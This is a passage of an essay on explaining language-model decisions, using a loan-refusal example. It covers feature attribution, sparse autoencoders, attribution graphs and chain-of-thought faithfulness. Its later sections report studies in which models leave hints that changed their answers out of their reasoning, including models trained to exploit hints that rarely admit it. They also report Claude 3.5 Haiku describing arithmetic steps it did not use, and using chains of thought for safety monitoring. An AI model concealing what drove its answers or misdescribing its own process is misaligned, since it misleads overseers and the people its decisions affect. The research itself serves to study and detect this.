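Explanation methods also disagree about real models. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often picked different features as the most important, or disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. The data scientists they asked mostly settled such conflicts by habit, such as trusting their favorite method. A bank that chose methods this way could pick the reason it preferred for refusing an applicant.

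Even with a single scoring method, equally accurate models can disagree about which features matter. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that carry much the same information, like the previous section's two records of missed payments. It proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and always place one feature above another, all at once. Averaging the scores of many models makes them stable but leaves the two records tied. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support, but an applicant needs to know about the one model used to assess him.

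### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make the most general criticism in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether someone who sees only the scores can work out how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan.

Their theorem assumes the following:

- The method is complete, and it is linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
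- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the person is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally qualify.

Under these assumptions, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

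specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the rule is meant to detect models in which more income lowers the chance of a loan. Sensitivity is the probability that it flags such a model, and specificity is the probability that it does not flag a model in which more income raises that chance. Both are worst-case probabilities over the family of models. Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives ½ for each, which already reaches the limit.

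The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. This is possible because the score also depends on what the model does at the baseline, which is far from the input. Models A and B are a small example of this.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight real datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method reliably beat guessing on images. The researchers also proved an average-case result for a very simple family of one-variable formulas, showing that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

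They did not test language models, and the theorem doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent, since it needs features with more than a few possible values. It does apply to integrated gradients on the numbers that represent a token. Several options remain. If the model is linear, like the lender's formula, all the usual methods describe it correctly. Gradients reliably show the effect of sufficiently small changes. And anyone who can run the model can change the income and see how the output changes. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

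If the lender wants to know what would happen without the missed payments, it should test that directly, because a general-purpose score may not contain the answer.

### Why attention doesn't add up

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue more specifically that additive scores poorly describe transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models.

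Suppose each "perfect" in a review should add 1.5 to the output, so two should add 3. An attention head can't easily do this, because its weights always add up to 1. For "perfect perfect", it averages two identical lists of numbers and gets the same list as for a single "perfect". Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer of any depth can't represent an additive model like this one, apart from trivial cases in which the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

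Their proof leaves out the information about word order that real models receive. With that information, a transformer could in theory count the words, but they argue that a network of reasonable size can't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text. They also trained small models such as BERT and GPT-2, with word order included, on data that followed an additive rule. The models' outputs hardly changed when "perfect" was repeated more times.

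Because of this, we shouldn't expect to predict the output for an edited text by subtracting the scores of the deleted words. Shapley values aren't wrong, though, since they still add up to the output for the original text.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two scores, a value v and an importance s. The output is a weighted average of the values:

F = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

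A word like "the" can have a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweigh it. When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten tokens, this formula predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. But it can't describe model A either. If "not" alone gives −1 and "bad" alone gives −3, any weighted average of the two lies between −3 and −1, but the output for "not bad" is +2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't cover the meaning of phrases.

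Scoring "not bad" as a single unit would solve this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring single features fails even for some very simple functions, and that scoring groups can succeed. But to choose the right groups for a letter, we would already need to know which words the model combines.

### Are the attention weights an explanation?

Attention heads compute a weight for every earlier token, and these weights can be read without a separate scoring method. In their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether such weights show which words mattered to a prediction. They used text classifiers that were much smaller than today's models and mostly had a single layer of attention. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones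 and get almost the same prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would ever produce such weights. When they trained whole models to use different weights, it was harder to keep the predictions the same, and the original weights carried more useful information about the words. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't necessarily disprove the first, since we may want a plausible explanation rather than the one true explanation.

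For someone who needs a faithful explanation, Jain and Wallace's doubts matter more. An attention weight shows how much a head takes from a position in the text, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the applicant. In later layers, the hidden state at "payments" also contains information from the words before it. A large model also has thousands of heads, and information can bypass them.

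### Scores for a long answer

Each token in a reply can have its own set of scores, one for each token of the input, so a letter of 300 tokens and a reply of 200 produce 60,000 scores. A scalarizer, as in the first section, would reduce the reply to one number, but *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

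Methods also differ in how they spread scores over the steps of a reply. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for this before comparing the methods. Some methods pick a few words that are enough to produce the output, some find a broader set that the output depends on, and some score nearly every word.

A language model can also answer from what it learned in training, without using the text it is given. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts several methods to separate the two cases. One of its rules counts a passage as a source of the answer if that passage receives at least an equal share of the total score. With four passages, at least one must receive a quarter or more of the total, so the rule will count at least one as a source even when the model ignored all four, unless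 every score is zero.

### Newer methods and larger models

Researchers keep developing better scores for large models. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to measure how each token affects the whole set of next-token probabilities, or the model's uncertainty. Its scores beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 tests on six language models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also uses second derivatives, which capture some of the interactions between words. It reports the best results on five measures based on deleting or inserting tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that only its own method stays faithful across two kinds of task on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024.

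In each case, the method's inventors ran the comparison. A method does well on these tests mostly by finding words whose removal changes the output, so the results show progress at ranking words, but not that the sizes of the scores mean what a reader would assume.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, asked a different question. They work at Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, and they wanted to know whether explanations survive ordinary noise. They scored words by deleting them one at a time, then altered the texts with typing errors, missing or reordered words, synonyms, or a translation into German and back. In 64,800 comparisons, they checked whether the most important word was still the same:

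| Model | Parameters | Top word changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% |

For the two small models, the top-scoring word changed in nearly half of the cases, even though the prediction almost never did. Zhang and colleagues say that auditors objected to such explanations in practice because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for flagging someone as a risk. The larger models look much better, but explaining a text with the 70-billion-parameter model costs about 636 times as much as with BERT.

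They warn that an explanation can be stable and still mislead people every time. A method that always chose the first word of the letter would be very stable. Something like this may have helped the larger models, because the study breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word, and every word ties when a model is so certain that no single deletion affects its answer. The study also can't separate the effect of size from that of design, because the two small models are an older type that reads the text in both directions.

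### What the scores are good for

Scores can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed, and found that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases the scores only had to suggest a problem that someone could then check.

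The sign of a Shapley value is also informative if a phrase always pushes the output in the same direction. In the previous section's table for the loan letter, the Shapley values of +3 for the missed payments and −1 for the hospital stay are a fair summary, because the missed payments never lower z and the hospital stay never raises it. *Shapley in Context* (2026) recommends Shapley values for financial text partly because they satisfy rules of this kind. Shapley values mislead for "not bad" because the effect of "bad" changes sign, and you can't tell from the scores alone when that happens.

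A lender could therefore use scores that are quick to compute to find the phrases worth testing, then test them by editing the letter. If it splits the letter into eight phrases, it can even compute exact Shapley values by running the model on all 256 combinations. But the lender can then also look up what the model does with any of those phrases removed. That lets it answer the applicant's question about his missed payments directly, which it could not do with the eight Shapley values alone, because each is an average.

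## Can we read the computation inside the model?

If the lender changes the name at the bottom of the letter and the model refuses less often, the lender learns that the name matters, but not why. The model may have inferred the applicant's religion, sex or age from it. Trying more names won't easily separate these, because a new name can change all three at once. Someone with access to the model's hidden states can look for the inference directly. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability and have developed several tools for it.

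### Is the information there, and does the model use it?

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. To find out whether the model infers religion, the lender could train a probe on the hidden states from a few thousand letters whose writers' religion it knows. If the probe then predicts religion correctly for new letters, the hidden states contain that information.

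Madsen and colleagues object that a model may not use the information a probe finds in it. In a small invented network, for example, the hidden state has two numbers, h₁ for missed payments and h₂ for religion, and the last step computes z = 2h₁ − 1. A probe that reads h₂ gets everyone's religion right, but h₂ has no effect on the decision. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

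To test whether the network uses h₂, we can change h₂ and let the network finish its computation. Here z stays the same, but it would change if the last step were z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 1. This test is called an intervention. Unlike an edit to the letter, it can change one inferred fact without changing any words.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, but the researchers found features for Texas in the hidden states. When they suppressed these and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore seems to work out the state first and then the capital, although the researchers also found a direct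 route from Dallas to Austin.

Interventions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, which is the validity problem again. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to make the synonym features six times as active as in an ordinary prompt about synonyms to get the model to give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

With probes, we have to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody thought of. As networks can store more features than they have numbers, a sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state h as a sum over a much longer list of candidate features, most of them inactive:

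h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, the same for every text, and each a says how active that feature is for the current token. The autoencoder is itself a small network. In the standard version, training reduces

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a letter that mentioned the missed payments and the hospital stay had the hidden state (0.5, 0.87). Ideally, a sparse autoencoder would return 1 for each of these two features, instead of the misleading 0.5, and 0 for long employment, because (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87).

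The features have no names, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label such as "late payments". Another copy of the model then uses the label to predict which new texts activate the feature.

The labels researchers give to features can be wrong even in simple cases. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to Anthropic's study of Haiku, describes a feature that the researchers took to mean "the sum ends in 5". It actually responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could catch the mistake because they could run every two-digit addition. A feature for late payments couldn't be checked this way, because no one can run every letter that mentions one.

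### Do the features belong to the model?

Sparse autoencoders can find different features each time they are trained on the same model. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting values. Only around 30% of the features were shared between runs. If the autoencoders had found the features that the model really uses, both runs should have given the same list. A lender that found a "late payments" feature in one run might not find it in the next.

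In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial hidden states out of 3,200 features that they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should recover. Each state had 100 numbers and about 20 active features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced 71% of the variation in the hidden states. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders recovered the common features but missed most of the rare ones, which the explanation of an unusual letter may depend on.

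They also trained autoencoders on real hidden states, mostly from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. For comparison, they trained others in which they fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to them. These are their headline results:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in hidden states reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of guesses based on the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
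| Accuracy in detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version that came closest to full training wasn't fully random, because its directions could still move some way from their random starting points. When the directions stayed fixed, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, so training does achieve something. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, but they don't claim that the method can't work. Still, a good label and a successful edit are weaker evidence than they seemed, since near-random directions can produce both.

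Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already become disappointed with sparse autoencoders for practical reasons. In March 2025, it reported tests of how well probes detected harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Ordinary probes on the hidden states worked better than probes restricted to sparse autoencoder features, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change. The team would pick concrete safety problems and use whatever method helped, however simple, rather than aim mainly to reverse-engineer whole networks.

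This seems right for a lender who already knows to ask about religion. A probe followed by an intervention takes less work than a sparse autoencoder and is probably more reliable. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to ask.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. To trace this, Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. It is made of features, each of which takes the hidden state at one layer as input and contributes to the substitute's outputs at that layer and later ones. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention weights from the original model and add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the substitute's outputs differ from the original's.

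They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has the value

contribution = activity of the first feature × weight between the two

and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming arrows. This is the same arithmetic as in the lender's formula, where two missed payments times 0.9 gave +1.8. But some of the weights here depend on the attention weights for this particular prompt, so they can change with the next one.

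Lindsey and colleagues drew such a graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes correctly with 95. Much simplified, it has two paths that run side by side:

```
about 36, about 60    -->  sum is about 92  --+

+-->  95
ends in 6, ends in 9  -->  sum ends in 5    --+
```

The first path estimates the size of the sum, about 92, and the second finds its last digit, 5, from what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit additions. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

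The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers checked it against Haiku itself. They reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6". The rest of the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model output 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Reversing "ends in 9" should then have made it add 6 to 6 for the last digit and output 92, but it output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes instead weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

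The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the conversation in which it answered 95 contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

The answer of 98 wouldn't refute the schoolbook account by itself, since 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1. Stronger evidence from inside the network is that Haiku's estimate of the size hardly depended on the last-digit path, whereas in the schoolbook method the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits. There could still be a carrying step in the parts that the graph doesn't explain, but it would have to be minor, because the two paths already account for the answer.

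The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that weren't arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is a real part of the model's computation, although addition follows unusually simple rules.

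### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of their published examples are short and have a clear right answer. The loan letter is longer and has no clear right answer, so the success rate may be lower for prompts like it.

One of the main gaps is attention. The graphs show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three options. The graph traced its answer, "B", to features on the option "1945", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph for the loan letter might likewise show that information from "missed two payments" reached the word "refuse", without showing why the model gave that phrase more weight than the hospital stay.

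The error nodes are another gap. The substitute for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the one for a smaller 18-layer model had 11.5%. With the error nodes included, the substitute's output for the prompt matches the original's exactly, but it is built to match, so this doesn't show that the two work in the same way. Without them, the 18-layer substitute chose the same next token as its original in about half of the test cases. The researchers had left out the easiest cases, so the overall rate of agreement would be a little higher. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace why Haiku had refused.

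A graph of active features also leaves out the features that stay inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and recognising a famous name switches them off. When Haiku makes up an answer, the explanation may be that these features were inactive, which the graph doesn't show. If the model usually excuses missed payments when a child is ill but didn't this time, the applicant would want to know about the feature that stayed inactive, and the graph would omit it.

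The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. They therefore sort related features into groups by hand, so the tidy diagram of the addition partly reflects their own choices.

In one test of how well the graphs predict interventions, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the real model. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse for later ones. That is respectable for research, but a lender would need predictions that hold across the whole network, because the letter is the input and the refusal is the output.

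### Turning hidden states into words

A more recent method skips the features and reads words from the hidden state directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July, call it the Jacobian lens. An older trick, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into logits. In early layers this gives gibberish, because those layers represent information differently from the last one. The new method translates first:

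word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W and norm are the model's usual output matrix and rescaling step. The matrix J estimates how a small change in h at this layer would change the final hidden states for the current token and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues compute J once for each layer by averaging over a thousand prompts. The formula produces a ranked list of words that the hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later.

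When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to count to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. When they gave it fabricated search results, the lists included "fake" and "injection".

The researchers also tested whether the model uses such words. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment with a Spanish text. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's hidden state. Asked which language the text was in, the model answered "French", and it named the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the text, it still wrote in Spanish. So the model used the word to name the language and the currency, but not to continue the text. Neither a probe nor the list of words could have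 shown this difference.

This looks like real progress. The lens needs no substitute model or hand-made labels, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, has replicated some of the findings on an open model. For the loan letter, the lender could look for words like "Muslim" or "Catholic" in the hidden states after the applicant's name, swap one for another, and see whether the refusals change.

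If no such word appeared, the lender couldn't conclude that religion had played no part. Dehaene and colleagues note that the parts of the hidden state that the lens picks out account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. Anthropic says that most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve those parts, so a bias that works like a habit could easily lie outside them. The basic lens also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Because J is an average over many other texts, a word on the list shows what the model tends to say in general, not how that word affected this application.

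Other researchers train a second language model to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them in English. Adam Karvonen and colleagues called theirs an activation oracle in 2025. A lender could ask the oracle whether the model had inferred the applicant's religion. But the oracle is also a language model and can give a fluent wrong answer, so its answers are best treated as suggestions to test with an intervention.

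### Could any short account be true?

Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding. They write that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". A model that can read any letter has to store an enormous number of facts, associations and exceptions. If one page could capture all of that, we could use the page instead of the network. So any description short enough for a person to read must leave out most of what the model does.

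I find it hard to disagree with this as a claim about the whole model. For a single output, Ameisen and colleagues give some idea of the price of brevity. They cut down the graph for one prompt, an acronym, and estimated how much of the important influence the remaining nodes still explained:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

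A person can study 27 nodes, but that leaves a good deal unexplained, and this was for one token of an acronym.

The usual reply is that a partial account of the model may be enough to tell the applicant whether his religion counted against him. Suppose the lender finds where the model represents his inferred religion, changes it to a different religion, and sees refusals fall from 90 in 100 runs to 60. If the intervention changed nothing else, his religion mattered, even if most of the network is still unexplained.

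But this works much better for showing that the model uses religion than for showing that it doesn't. If the refusals stay at 90, the model may represent religion somewhere else as well, or have a backup route. To rule that out, the lender would need something close to the complete account that, according to the first argument, it can't have. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their method found no problem in a safety check, that would be only very modest evidence that there was none. Lenders mostly hope to find that the model doesn't use religion, and comparing decisions across thousands of letters is still the better test of that.

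A partial account can also mislead even if everything in it is true. It might correctly say that the missed payments pushed the model towards refusal, but omit a second path, from the name, that was just as strong. Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason, so the lender would have to know roughly how much of the decision its account covers. The completeness score is meant to measure this, but it describes the graph of the substitute, not the model itself.

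### What one explanation takes

All these methods require access to the model's hidden states, and most also require its parameters. A bank that runs an open model has both, but if it rents a model, usually only the developer can use these methods.

The amount of preparation varies a lot between methods. A probe needs labelled examples and very little computing. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each sparse autoencoder, which covers one layer of a model with 2 billion parameters. Covering all 26 layers would take about 13 days on that processor, and the models banks might want to use are far larger. The lender would have to repeat at least some of this work whenever it changed the model.

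Somebody then has to read the attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that when a graph works, a trained person can often spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking this picture with interventions can take longer. Each graph explains one token, so one graph is enough if the model answers with the single word "refuse" but not if it writes its reasoning first.

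A lender that refuses 1,000 people a month would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours of specialist work just to read the graphs. If a quarter of the graphs were informative, 750 applicants would still have no explanation. These tools make more sense for a few cases, for instance when a comparison of many decisions suggests that applicants' names affect the outcome and the lender needs to find out why.

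## Can we ask the model for its reasons?

A specialist needs an hour or two to get the overall picture from an attribution graph for a single token. Asking the model why it refused an applicant takes a few seconds, works on a rented model, and produces a reply the applicant can read. Researchers call these replies self-explanations, and many already rely on them. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to make models interpretable. In medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

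### Reasons written after the answer

Suppose the model has answered "refuse" and the lender asks why. The model predicts its reply token by token from the letter, the word "refuse" and the question. Text that looks like a good reason for the refusal gets a high probability, whether or not that reason influenced the refusal.

Models can even write reasons for answers they never gave. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a model had got wrong, gave it the correct answers, and had it write step-by-step explanations for those. As worked examples in later prompts, these explanations were on average more useful than the model's explanations of its own wrong answers. But a lender needs the reasons for the decision the model actually made.

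### Reasons written before the answer

A chain of thought is different because it becomes part of the input from which the model predicts its answer. If the model writes that two missed payments outweigh four years in a job, it becomes more likely to answer "refuse". The text can influence the decision in this way but still omit the deciding factor.

In this invented example, the model is run 100 times on an applicant's letter. In 80 runs its reasoning focuses on the missed payments and it refuses, and in 20 it focuses on the hospital stay and approves. When the letter is signed with a different name, each line of reasoning, with its decision, occurs 50 times. In every run the decision follows from the reasoning, which never mentions the name, but changing the name prevents 30 refusals. A refused applicant who read the reasoning from his own run would learn something true about how the model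 reached its decision, but not that his name had made that reasoning more likely.

### Are these texts explanations at all?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the reasons a model gives for its output are not explanations. In his view, an explanation has to be grounded in the process that produced the output, such as in the training data, the parameters or the hidden states. When a model is asked to explain itself, it runs again and predicts more text. It can't report how it produced the output unless this new run has access to a record of that process. Sarkar thinks the same holds when someone asks for the answer and the explanation in one prompt. The request may change the answer, but the explanation is still not grounded in the process that produced it. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem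 to describe.

He illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

The argument depends on its "if" clause. Within one conversation, a language model has some access to its earlier computation, because attention heads take information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, including those from which the model predicted "refuse". It may not use this information when it writes its reasons, and ordinary training doesn't specifically reward it for doing so. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, although its attribution graph showed no carrying, which suggests that models often write the textbook answer instead. But this finding covers only one model and one question, and other models or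 training could give a different result.

Sarkar also counts LIME and SHAP as real explanations, although they can compute their scores from the model's inputs and outputs alone. If a reliable connection to the model's behaviour is enough for them, it should be enough for a self-explanation too. So we have to test whether self-explanations have that connection.

### Hints that models don't mention

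In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts. Some prompts included worked examples whose correct answer was always the first option, and others suggested an answer. The models of the time often followed these cues to a wrong answer and justified it in their chains of thought without mentioning the cue. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. The model chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options swapped places, it chose B again, now "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins.

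According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues' results refute the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. The results may not quite show this, because the reasoning changed along with the answer. The cue may therefore have influenced the answer through the text, as the name did in the example of the 100 runs. Either way, a reader of the text would not have learned about the cue.

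Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, also often leave out what changed their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, such as the supposed opinion of an expert or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When the researchers rewarded models during training for exploiting such hints, the models learned to exploit them, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

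Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models, the newest from early 2026. He asked each model 498 exam questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the hints were written, and the sixth only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, a written hint apparently made the model switch to the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought in these runs acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate of acknowledgment averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained very little of the difference between models.

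Young also tried a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's answer key lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
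| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer database | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give such different results for the professor's hint that it is hard to say whether models usually acknowledge this kind of hint or only about half the time. One reason may be that the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on him. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young thinks the difference may come from his more explicit hints, updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

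The experiment may also wrongly count some explanations as unfaithful. Young ran each question once with each hint, so a model could have changed its answer by chance. If it didn't mention the hint, its explanation was counted as unfaithful even though the hint hadn't influenced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of self-explanations because both answers and explanations can vary between identical runs. Even so, random variation can't easily explain why models acknowledged some hints much more often than others.

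Most people see only the model's reply, not the chain of thought before it. By a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress mentions of the hint. A simpler explanation is that he instructed them to select exactly one answer, so there was little reason for the replies to include anything else. Either way, a bank that copied such a reply into its letter would leave out the hint.

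Newer models' replies don't necessarily mention the hint more often. In Young's count, 72.5% of DeepSeek-R1's replies mentioned it, but only 5.3% of those from the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did.

### When the model needs its notes

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these experiments equate leaving out a hint with being unfaithful. This assumes that a model's computation can be turned into a neat step-by-step account, but any readable text has to leave something out. It is fair to object to calling every such text a false account of the model, but an explanation is still little help to an applicant if it omits what decided his case.

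METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more practical view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its experiments suggest that the chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps with tasks requiring memory or planning. If a model can't do a task without writing down intermediate results, those results will be in the text. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, models' reasoning steps were almost always faithful when the task required them, and METR built a detector that could usually detect when a model had used a clue, even if the chain of thought was unfaithful.

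This fits an earlier finding by Tamera Lanham and colleagues. In 2023, they cut short or altered the chains of thought of Claude models, and the effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task.

Suppose the loan applicant attaches a year of bank statements and the model has to work out how much he can afford to repay each month. It will probably need to write down his income, rent and other debts, and anyone can check these figures. If it gets his rent wrong and then refuses the loan, the text may well show the mistake that led to the refusal. But a model doesn't need to write anything down to respond to a name or a spelling mistake. The chain of thought is therefore most informative about the hard parts of a decision, but the influences that applicants have most reason to worry about may not require any written steps.

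### Can explanations help us predict a model?

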